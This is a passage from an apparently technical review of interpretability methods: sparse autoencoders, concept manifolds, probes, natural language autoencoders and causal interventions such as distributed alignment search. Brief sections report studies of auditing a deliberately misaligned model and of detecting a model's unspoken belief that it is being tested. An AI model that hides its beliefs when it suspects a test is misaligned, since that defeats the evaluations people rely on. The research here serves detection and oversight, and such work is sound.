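3. The decoder has a fixed vector dᵢ for each latent and rebuilds the activation as ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c, where c is a constant vector.
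4. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …). The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active latents.

The decoder vectors usually have a fixed length of one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every z and lengthening every d, without switching any latents off. The penalty also reduces the values of latents that should be strongly active, so later designs limit the number of active latents in other ways. JumpReLU has a learned threshold for each latent and sets values below it to zero. TopK keeps the k largest latent values for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

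Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this loss would be just as low if nobody could make sense of the latents. A person or a language model names the latents afterwards, by reading the passages on which each is most active and guessing what they have in common. The main evidence for the method is that these guesses often look right. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, list latents that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script in language models, to barbers and the shadows of dogs in vision models, and to binding sites in models of proteins.

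The sparsity penalty can still distort what a latent stands for. Suppose one latent responds to words beginning with S and another to the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but the penalty is lower if the decoder vector for "short" includes part of the other vector, so that only the "short" latent has to be active. The other latent then responds to words that begin with S, except for "short". *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this absorption. The exception comes from the SAE's loss, so the network may well encode the first letter of "short" in the same way as any other first letter.

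### What each encoder can isolate

Hindupur and colleagues ask how concepts must be arranged for each latent to respond to just one of them. The encoder computes a list of scores, v = Wh + b, and then applies a non-linear step, which they describe as a projection because it replaces the scores with the nearest list in a permitted set. For ReLU, the set contains every list without negative entries. For TopK, the lists must also have at most k non-zero entries. The scores (2, −1, 0.5) therefore become (2, 0, 0.5) under ReLU and (2, 0, 0) under TopK with k = 1. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a projection onto lists of zeros and ones, which determines the latents that are on.

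An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations from few latents, and its encoder must compute those latents with a single projection. An SAE can therefore miss a good sparse description of the activations because its encoder can't compute it.

The permitted set also determines the shape of each latent's receptive field, the region of activation space in which the latent is active. A ReLU latent is active wherever w·h + b is positive, which is one side of a hyperplane (the many-dimensional equivalent of a flat surface). JumpReLU shifts this boundary but keeps it flat. Either kind of latent can isolate a concept only if a hyperplane separates that concept from all the others. A TopK latent is active where its score is among the k highest. Its receptive field is a union of pyramids, so concepts have to differ in direction. They should also occupy the same number of dimensions, because k is the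 same for every input.

Suppose three concepts differ only in magnitude, with activations along some direction at 0 for no pain, 1 for mild pain and 3 for severe pain. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a cut-off. It can isolate severe pain with a cut-off at 2, but it can't isolate mild pain, because whichever side of a cut-off contains 1 also contains 0 or 3. TopK with k = 1 and no constants in the encoder can't separate mild from severe pain, because tripling the activation triples every score and leaves the same latent with the highest one. Adding constants can make this separation possible. For example, if two latents have scores x and 2x − 2, the first is higher at 1 and the second is higher at 3.

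Yet a single ReLU latent can reconstruct all three activations perfectly. It takes the values 0, 1 and 3, so pain appears as one feature that varies in strength. Three latents that each respond to one of the points can also reconstruct the activations perfectly, and then pain appears as three separate features. The activations fit both descriptions equally well, so a researcher would report a magnitude code or one coordinate per concept depending on the encoder she chose.

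Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, an SAE that can give the description with three features. Each latent has a prototype p, a point in activation space, and its score is −λ‖h − p‖², so latents with nearby prototypes score highest. The permitted set contains all lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one. Projecting the scores onto this set switches off latents whose prototypes are distant, but the number of active latents can vary. With prototypes at 0, 1 and 3 and λ = 1, each level of pain activates only its own latent.

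| Encoder | Where a latent is active | How concepts must be arranged for latents to isolate them |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or JumpReLU | On one side of a hyperplane | A hyperplane separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | In a union of pyramids | Concepts differ in direction and have equal dimensionality |
| SpaDE | Near a prototype | Concepts are far apart in Euclidean distance |

They compared the designs on four datasets and scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. The simplest dataset was clusters of points in two dimensions. A straight line could separate each outer cluster from the rest, but not the clusters near the origin. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK did rather poorly on both. SpaDE reached 1 on both, though it tended to split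 one cluster in two.

Another dataset had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. The smallest cluster needed k = 8. The other SAEs used more latents for the larger clusters and explained more than 80 per cent of the variance in nearly all of them.

The remaining two datasets came from neural networks. On two-layer transformers that had learned an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best latents matched parts of speech with an F1 of 1, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. Hindupur and colleagues also trained SAEs with 200 latents on DINOv2, a vision model, using photographs of ten kinds of object. SpaDE's latents were the most specific for every class and perfectly specific for four, including French horns and petrol pumps.

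These experiments show convincingly that the choice of encoder affects which concepts an SAE can isolate. They are weaker evidence that SpaDE is closer to the network's own format. SpaDE's prototypes are suited to compact clusters, and Hindupur and colleagues studied only concepts that exclude one another, whereas a real activation often represents many properties at once. If ten yes-or-no properties combine freely and each combination forms a cluster, SpaDE needs 1,024 prototypes to give every cluster its own latent, while ten directions would be enough to represent the properties. The F1 scores also depend on labels, because somebody had to decide that parts of speech and classes of photograph were the concepts to look for.

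Hindupur and colleagues recommend choosing an SAE design that fits the layout of the data, and don't claim that SpaDE is best for every purpose. Their advice is hard to follow when the researcher is trying to find out what that layout is.

### Concepts as directions and concepts as points

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts such as dates, temperatures and colours, whose values form a curve or surface, called a manifold, in activation space. Each value is a separate point on the manifold, and nearby points have similar meanings, whereas a concept encoded as a direction varies only in strength. They model an activation as the sum of a few points, one from the manifold of each concept present. The linear representation hypothesis is then the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray.

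An SAE can reconstruct a manifold by capture, in which a small, fixed group of latents spans the space containing the manifold. It can also tile the manifold, with each latent active on only part of it. Bhalla and colleagues call the tiling "shattering" if the parts hardly overlap and "dilution" if many redundant latents cover the same parts.

In the circle code for the numbers from 0 to 99, the sparsity setting can decide between these outcomes. If two latents can be active at once, four latents, pointing in the positive and negative directions of the two axes, reconstruct every number exactly. If only one can be active, the same four latents leave 18 per cent of the variance unexplained, while twenty latents spaced evenly round the circle, each covering five numbers, leave less than 1 per cent. Researchers using different settings would therefore find either two axes or twenty separate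 features in the same activations.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations made by mixing points from 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. TopK SAEs with 512 latents captured the shapes best when about four latents were active. With fewer active latents, the SAEs split shapes among unrelated groups of latents, and with many more, they diluted the shapes.

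They then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B and analysed those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. On average, the SAEs used many more latents to reconstruct a manifold than there were dimensions in the space containing it, so they were diluting the manifolds. The latents' receptive fields also depended on the SAE's encoder. Around the representations of the days of the week, the standard SAE divided the space by flat boundaries and the TopK SAE divided it by angle, as Hindupur and colleagues' analysis would predict.

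The result for years is the most relevant to format. Most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which were active for years ending in that digit, and others for the decade. Bhalla and colleagues interpret these latents as tiles on a continuous curve. A researcher who saw only the latents could reasonably have reported that the network encodes years by their digits.

They argue that an SAE with low reconstruction error must have preserved the geometry, even though no single latent shows it. To recover it, they grouped latents by which became active together and which became active in turn. For colours, days and temperature, this worked better than comparing the directions of the decoder vectors. It also revealed a new manifold for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They describe the procedure as a workaround until there are methods that treat geometric objects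 as the basic units. Their reference manifolds also depend on the researcher's choices, because they come from templates that varied one chosen concept at a time.

### Do the features belong to the network?

If SAE latents reflect what a network has learned, an SAE trained on a network with random weights should do much worse. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They scored each latent by having a language model describe what activated it and then use that description to judge whether the right tokens were highlighted in other examples. In the larger models, latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained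 ones. Scores were near chance only in a control where each token received new random numbers every time it appeared.

The latents may partly reflect the text itself. Any particular word is absent from most sentences, so the input is already sparse, and a random network may preserve much of that sparsity. But latents in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random networks mostly still responded to only one or a few, a difference the scores did not capture.

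Heap and colleagues also mention two earlier experiments, one on single-layer language models and one on chess models, in which trained networks clearly did better. They suggest that chess differs because a useful concept, such as a knight fork, does not have to be rare. Their own result is therefore a better argument against relying on average scores than against the latents themselves.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the SAE instead of the network in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Using the language model Gemma 2 2B, they kept either the encoder weights or the decoder vectors at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. The restricted SAEs scored 0.69 on whether single latents match known concepts and 0.73 on targeted edits to the model's output, while fully trained ones scored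 0.72 on both.

One of the restricted versions was only partly random, because each decoder vector could move until its cosine similarity to its random starting point fell to 0.8. In a space with more than 2,000 dimensions, that is enough movement to reach a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction. But Korznikov and colleagues report that the version with completely fixed decoder vectors remained competitive too.

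They also tested SAEs on artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 out of 3,200 known vectors in 100 dimensions. When all the vectors were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some vectors were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the vectors and the others 7 to 9 per cent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations reasonably well from mostly wrong directions, even when the activations really are sparse sums of directions.

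Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their initial weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features across seeds. TopK SAEs were less consistent than ReLU SAEs at the same sparsity, so TopK's success on the artificial data may not carry over to real networks.

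Bhalla and colleagues reply that different seeds may produce equally good tilings of the same manifold. On the number circle, shifting all twenty latents along by two numbers gives a new set of features that explains exactly as much variance. If they are right, SAEs trained with different seeds should match more closely in their groups of latents than in individual latents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* offers some support for this, saying that broad clusters of meaning may be more stable than single latents, and that common, clear features tend to recur while rare ones vary a good deal.

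Other defenders have looked for independent confirmation. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines latents that are active on more than a tenth, or even half, of all tokens, which researchers had suspected were artefacts. Some of these latents encode a token's position and others relate to entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Earlier studies of language models had described both kinds of feature. Agreement between different methods is better evidence than a high score from the SAE alone.

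Neither defence shows that one SAE's list of latents is the list the network uses. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, which does not establish what format the network uses.

### Searching for a concept by its logic

Researchers can also look for a specific concept without labels if they know how its values should relate to one another. Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt did this for truth in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be. They trained a linear probe with outputs between 0 and 1 to minimise

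(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

where p⁺ is the output for a statement and p⁻ the output for its negation. The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to one. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 for everything. The resulting probe correlated well with the truth, although its training used no information about which statements were true.

Hänni, writing for a small research team, generalized this approach. The researcher writes down relations that a concept should satisfy, converts them into a loss and searches the network for features that satisfy them. For example, a preference should be transitive. In a network that predicts the motion of a physical system, energy should stay constant over time but differ between starting states. The method could in principle find a network's utility function when researchers don't know the utilities and so can't label them. The team had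 not yet run the new experiments that Hänni proposed.

The search works only if the relations single out the right concept. Given n pairs of a statement and its negation, there are 2ⁿ ways to label one member of each pair true, and all of them have zero loss, though only one is correct. Restricting the search to linear probes may exclude most of the incorrect labelings, but perhaps not the one that matches what most people believe, since negating a statement also reverses whether most people believe it. Hänni acknowledges that utility has the same problem, because the expected value of any random variable satisfies the proposed relations.

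The relations also constrain only the concept's values, not how the network encodes them. Any assumption about format comes from the set of candidate features, and Burns and colleagues considered only linear probes. The success of their probes is therefore no stronger evidence for a linear format than the success of a linear probe trained on labels.

### Translating activations into text

A more recent approach describes activations in ordinary language instead of as a list of SAE latents. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer free-form questions about another model's activations. Researchers already know the answers to the training questions, so the method still relies on a kind of label.

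Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in the case of the Russian replies, don't need known answers. Each consists of two adapted copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and generates a short description. The reconstructor predicts the activation from that description. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, as in an SAE, but the code is a text of fewer than 500 tokens.

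This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries, written by another model, of the passage that produced the activation. They then penalise the verbalizer for departing too far from what it learned at this stage. The descriptions explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance after the initial stage and 60 to 80 per cent at the end, so summarising the input is enough to reach roughly half of the final figure.

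Several results suggest that the descriptions carry information about the network. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French hardly affects the reconstruction, so the information seems to lie in their ordinary meaning and not in a hidden code. In another test, automated agents had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Some agents using natural language autoencoders succeeded without access to the model's training data, whereas SAEs didn't reliably help.

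The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several tokens. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that, with further training, descriptions become more useful for predicting behaviour but include more unsupported details. Chen proposes training on the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of a single reconstruction. In tests on three model families, this kept the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details.

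Šekrst and Geld object to the criterion itself, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence for this from a similar system that Chalnev built. Its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

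The objection matters most when a description attributes a belief to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made prompts more realistic and found that the descriptions then mentioned a test less often, or at least no more often. They took this as evidence that the method can detect a model's unspoken belief that it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that an internal state that tracked only how artificial the prompt looked would give the same result.

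These methods may also add little to what we can learn by reading the conversation itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a study in which tools that read activations didn't help agents predict a model's behaviour any better than the transcript alone did.

All these methods assume that language can express the content of an activation. The 20 to 40 per cent of variance that the descriptions don't capture might include content that is hard to put into words, or might only reflect imperfect training. Even a perfect reconstruction would reveal little about format. Suppose one network stores 37 in the magnitude code and another stores it in the digit code. A verbalizer for either could output "thirty-seven", and each reconstructor could learn to turn those words back into the right vector. The two descriptions would then be identical, and the difference in format would exist only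 in the weights of the verbalizers and reconstructors.

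## The case for interventions as the test of format

If format depends on what the rest of the network responds to, the most direct test is to change an activation and see how the network's later layers respond. On this view, a layout belongs to the network if changing the activation according to that layout changes the output in the way that a change in the encoded variable should.

An intervention can distinguish the magnitude code from the digit code, even though a linear probe for the value scores perfectly on both. Suppose the network has to name the number, and a researcher suspects that it stores tens and units separately. She runs it on 37 and 42, then copies the units part of the activation for 42 into the activation for 37. In the digit code, this gives the activation for 32, so the network should answer "thirty-two". The magnitude code has only one coordinate, so she can copy either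 all of it or none of it, and the network will answer "forty-two" or "thirty-seven".

### Information that a probe can read but the network ignores

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small hand-built network for a task called hierarchical equality. The network receives two pairs of inputs and has to decide whether the pairs are alike in being equal or unequal:

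(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. With inputs of 0 or 1, the first layer computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

and h₃ and h₄ do the same for the second pair. A linear probe can compute h₁ − h₂, which equals x₁ − x₂, so it can tell perfectly which of the first two inputs is larger.

The network never uses that fact. Its second layer gives h₁ and h₂ identical weights, so only their sum, a = h₁ + h₂, has any effect. This sum is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. Replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) in the first two units reverses the probe's answer and changes nothing further on. Replacing it with (0, 0) changes the network's answer. With b = h₃ + h₄, the final output is

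y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)),

where zero means true. (The paper prints the 0.99 weights without the minus sign that its stated output requires.)

The simplest interventions on real models push the activation along a direction or remove its component in that direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses both to test a direction that separates languages. It also pushes the activation by the same distance in random directions, because any large disturbance might affect the output. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) set a graded variable, verb bias, to chosen values. Verb bias reflects which sentence structures tend to follow a verb. They edited it along a low-dimensional direction in steering vectors extracted from language models, and the models' preferences between structures shifted systematically.

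### One swap, step by step

Tests like these check whether the output shifts in a predicted way. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same result as changing the matching part of the network. Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, which replace part of the activation on one input, the base, with the same part of the activation on another, the source.

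The natural algorithm for hierarchical equality has two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether the first pair matches and B₂ records whether the second does, and the answer is true if B₁ equals B₂. The base input (1, 1, 1, 0) and the source input (1, 0, 1, 1) each have one matching pair, so the answer is false for both. But if B₁ takes its value from the source while B₂ keeps its value from the base, both variables are false and the answer becomes true.

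In the hand-built network, the first-layer activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) for the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) for the source. Copying the first two units from the source into the base gives (1, 0, 1, 0). This makes a and b both 1 and y 0, so the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts. Neither input produces that output by itself, so copying the whole activation would not have produced it either.

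Variables in trained networks rarely have neurons to themselves. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a two-unit network for "x₁ and x₂". Its units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first variable should turn false into true. Copying h₁ brings the sum to only 1.54, so the swap fails. If the researcher first undoes the rotation, then copies the first coordinate and restores the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the swap succeeds. The network had the two variables all along, but not in separate neurons.

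### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the rotation. It starts with a trained network, whose weights stay fixed, and a hypothesised algorithm for the same task. Then:

1. Choose a base and a source, and run the algorithm with one variable swapped. This gives the expected output.
2. Run the network on both inputs and multiply each activation at one layer by a rotation matrix R.
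3. Copy a set number of the rotated coordinates from the source to the base, undo the rotation and let the network finish its computation.
4. Compare the network's output with the expected one, and adjust R by gradient descent to bring them closer together.
5. After many such swaps, report the share in which the two outputs match. This is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

The edited activation is

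h′ = R⁻¹(m · R h_source + (1 − m) · R h_base),

where m is 1 for the coordinates to be copied and 0 for the others. The rotation is the alignment map, the function that re-expresses the activation so that different parts stand for different variables. Geiger and colleagues note that any invertible, differentiable function would do in principle, but they use rotations because others are harder to implement efficiently. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) states the method in the more general form, with some coordinates set aside for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

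In the original method, the researcher also chooses how many coordinates to copy. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number too. This version made it practical to analyse the language model Alpaca on questions such as whether a price lies between two numbers.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on small three-layer networks that had learned hierarchical equality perfectly, with random vectors as the objects. They compared the natural algorithm with two others that also solve the task. One computes only whether the first pair matches and leaves the rest to the final step. The other stores only the identity of the first object.

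| Variables in the hypothesised algorithm | IIA in the first layer, learned rotation | Best IIA without rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 0.88–1.00 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.85–0.99 | 0.64 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50 |

Chance is 0.5. The ranges cover networks with 16 or 32 units per layer and several choices of how many coordinates to copy. The figures for learned rotations are somewhat inflated, because they are the best of three runs and come from the swaps used to train the rotation. But the same procedure failed on the identity of the first object, so it doesn't simply fit whatever a researcher proposes. DAS also could not raise IIA above chance on a small untrained network. It could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, so a high score in a very wide layer means little without an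 untrained-network baseline.

Even a perfect IIA may not show how a subspace encodes a relation. Geiger and colleagues also studied a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, where the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A 256-dimensional subspace in layer 9 gave an IIA of 1.00 for whether the first word entails the second. They then trained a second rotation inside this subspace and found that it split into the identities of the two words with an IIA of 0.98. The layer stored the two words separately, in what they call a "data structure", and copying both words also copies the relation between them. The same test on the equality network gave chance accuracy, so its subspace held the relation without the object's identity.

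### The onion code

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) is the best example of interventions exposing an unexpected format. Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single vector as memory. Each network was given up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and had to repeat them in order. Each token it produced became its next input. They trained five networks of each memory size, from 48 to 1,024 units, on a million sequences.

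After a network reads a sequence, its memory has to hold all of it. Csordás and colleagues first hypothesised that each position has its own linear subspace. They tested this with a form of DAS that learns a rotation and which rotated coordinates belong to each position. They swapped about half the positions between two sequences and counted a success only if the network produced the mixed sequence exactly. The swaps succeeded in the largest networks and failed in the others. Their second hypothesis was that each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own subspace. This also accounted for the medium-sized networks, though only partly for those with 128 units. Both hypotheses failed almost completely for the two smallest sizes.

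| Units in the memory | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences repeated correctly (%) | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Swaps, one subspace per position (%) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Swaps, one subspace per pair of tokens (%) | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Token replacements, onion code (%) | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

These failures ruled out two layouts but didn't suggest another, so Csordás and colleagues inspected the networks' gates, which control how much of each new token enters the memory. In a network with 1,024 units, different gates closed sharply at different positions, which left each token in its own coordinates. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together. This suggested that each token enters at a smaller scale than the one before, so that its direction encodes which token it is and its magnitude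 encodes its position. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off the tokens layer by layer.

They built a toy model in which each token has 0.4 times the magnitude of the previous one. If A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), the sequence ABA becomes

(1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.16 × (1, 0) = (1.16, 0.4).

The first coordinate is larger, so the model outputs A. It receives this A as its next input and subtracts (1, 0). This leaves (0.16, 0.4), so it outputs B. Subtracting 0.4 × B leaves (0.16, 0), so the last token is A. The factor must be below a half so that the later tokens together can't outweigh the current one.

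All three positions share the same two coordinates, so no linear subspace contains the second token alone. But someone who knows the code can easily change that token by adding 0.4 × (A − B) to the memory, which gives (1.56, 0), the code for AAA.

The intervention on the trained networks works the same way. It uses a learned vector for each token and a learned scale for each position. To replace a token, it subtracts the old token's vector from the new one's, scales the difference, and adds the result. It succeeded 83 per cent of the time in networks with 48 units and 87 per cent in those with 64. When Csordás and colleagues fixed the two parameters that make the scale depend on position, accuracy fell to 21 per cent.

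To check whether DAS was too weak to find subspaces in such small networks, the researchers trained networks that didn't receive their own outputs during the reply, which makes peeling impossible. With 64 units, these networks stored pairs of tokens in linear subspaces, and DAS found them with 95 per cent accuracy. DAS's failure in the original networks is therefore good evidence that they had no such subspaces.

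Ordinary probes would have been misleading. On the 64-unit networks that used the onion code, a linear probe recovered 1 per cent of the sequences and a non-linear (MLP) probe recovered 4 per cent, while a probe designed to peel off one token at a time recovered 97 per cent.

The last row of the table is also a problem for the view that interventions identify format. In networks with 1,024 units, the onion intervention succeeds 94 per cent of the time, and swapping separate subspaces succeeds every time. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the onion intervention works there because the gates close in order of position in every network. A scale that shrinks at different rates in different coordinates can imitate this sharp closing well enough for the intervention to succeed. Two quite different layouts can therefore pass the test in the same network, and the only evidence for one over the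 other is the behaviour of the gates and a few points of accuracy.

The case for the onion code in the smallest networks is stronger because the rival layouts failed there, the control ruled out a weak method, and the gates showed how the code could arise. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that such a code suits only tasks that retrieve items in a fixed order. They found it only in small GRUs, possibly because it is compact. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, far too many for each to have its own independent direction in 64 dimensions, whereas the onion code needs only 30 directions.

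### What representation adds to an explanation

Interventions can show that a network behaves as if it ran a certain algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that this is what it means for a system to implement an algorithm. In their definition, a translation first re-expresses the system's state in new variables without losing information, as a rotation does. Groups of these variables then become the variables of the algorithm, discarding distinctions that don't affect the algorithm. Whether a system meets this definition depends on which translations are permitted, which might be only linear maps or all invertible maps.

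A network's internal state represents something because of its causal role. Suppose the first pair of objects are shapes and the second pair are faces. Whatever realises B₂ then represents that the two faces have the same expression, because the faces determine its state and its state affects the answer as that judgement should. This satisfies Harding's criteria of Information and Use. It can also satisfy Misrepresentation, since setting B₂ to false when both faces are smiling produces a wrong answer.

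Misrepresentation is harder to establish when a network follows the algorithm only approximately. Some more complicated algorithm will reproduce all the network's mistakes, and judged against that algorithm, they aren't mistakes. To call them mistakes, a researcher has to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that this preference may be justified if simpler algorithms better predict what a system will do.

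Prediction also explains why representations are worth including. If a child solves the task by judging each pair and then comparing the two judgements, she should be able to do it with arrows as soon as she can tell up from down. But the prediction depends on how she implements the algorithm. A contrived mapping might fit every answer so far and give no reason to expect the right value of B₂ for a new kind of object. If the algorithm uses vehicles "native to how the system works", the prediction is much more secure. In language models, for example, Huang and colleagues located causal variables with linear maps and used them to predict how models would perform on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

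Geiger, Harding and Icard treat linearity as a heuristic. It is a sensible first guess about which vehicles are native, because a later layer can easily read a linear layout and researchers have used linear maps to find causal variables in tasks from arithmetic to factual recall. Causal abstraction itself doesn't require linearity, but an explanation does need some restriction on the maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that unrestricted maps can align almost any network with any algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that result and still count such cases as implementation, though not necessarily as good explanations. They expect that the right restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks and between tasks.

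Their defence is sound as an account of implementation, but it gives interventions a smaller role in settling format. A successful intervention shows that a researcher can control the network through a layout. Evidence that the network itself uses that layout has to come partly from how well the layout predicts behaviour on inputs that were not used to find it.

### Curved variables in pretrained language models

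Geiger, Harding and Icard also state that nobody knew of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Whether this still holds depends on what counts as non-linear.

The strongest evidence against it comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, which Geiger co-wrote. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its layer-28 activations for each answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through these averages. The curve was a loop for days and months, and open for letters and ages. To test whether the curve affects the model's behavior, they moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

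Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. The circle code for numbers has the same property, since the midpoint of the straight line from 20 to 70 is the centre of the circle, which encodes no number.

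Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model gives without intervention. For days, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For ages, it was 5.21 along the curve and 13.49 along the line. They also searched for activations that would make the output change in the natural way. For days, the curve accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in the path they found, compared with 42 per cent for the straight line. That search covered only 32 dimensions of the subspace in which they had fitted the curve, so it was not fully independent of the first result.

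*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar effect in a language model's predictions of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the predictions far too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to its original value.

These results show that straight lines are the wrong guide to what lies between two values, but the variable may still have a linear subspace. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curves inside a 64-dimensional linear subspace, and the loop of days fits the description of a multi-dimensional linear feature, which Geiger, Harding and Icard explicitly allow for. A revision of their paper cites the new work and keeps the original sentence.

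Lee and colleagues use a looser standard that counts as non-linear both the circles and the spirals of numbers that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B use to add. The statement is out of date by that standard. The onion code is non-linear in a stricter sense, because several variables share one subspace and no linear swap can change one of them alone. Lee and colleagues list that layout only for GRUs, so the statement still seems correct in the stricter sense.

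Wurgaft and colleagues detected the curve for days of the week by testing the points between the days. Interchange interventions alone would not have revealed such curves. Copying the values in the subspace for days from one run to another should work whether the seven days lie on a circle, on a line or in no order, because the model produces those values by itself.

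## Whether a successful linear probe shows a linear format

In the number example, a linear probe recovered the value from the digit code, although the code stores no magnitude. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) argues that this problem is general. If a network with random weights has enough units, a linear probe will recover almost any smooth property of the network's input, so a high score is compatible with two very different layouts.

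In the first, the probed factors dominate the activation. Kutluozen and colleagues call this a linear world model and write the activation as

f(x) = Wz(x) + μ + ε(x),

where z(x) contains the factors behind input x (such as the positions of the objects in a picture), scaled to unit variance and uncorrelated with one another. W is a matrix, μ is a constant and ε(x) is everything that a linear function of the factors can't predict. The definition requires ε to have little variance compared with Wz.

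In the second layout, the activation is a large collection of non-linear functions of the input. The factors can be read from it, but most of its variance is unrelated to them. A grid drawn on a flat sheet of card is like a linear world model of the two coordinates. The second layout is like the same card bent upwards in a complicated way, so that the grid still looks regular from directly above. A linear probe is equivalent to the view from directly above, so it can't detect the bending.

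### Why random features are readable

Suppose each coordinate of an activation is a randomly chosen function of the input, such as a cosine with a random frequency and phase. A linear probe can compute any weighted sum of these functions, and a weighted sum of enough cosines can approximate almost any smooth curve.

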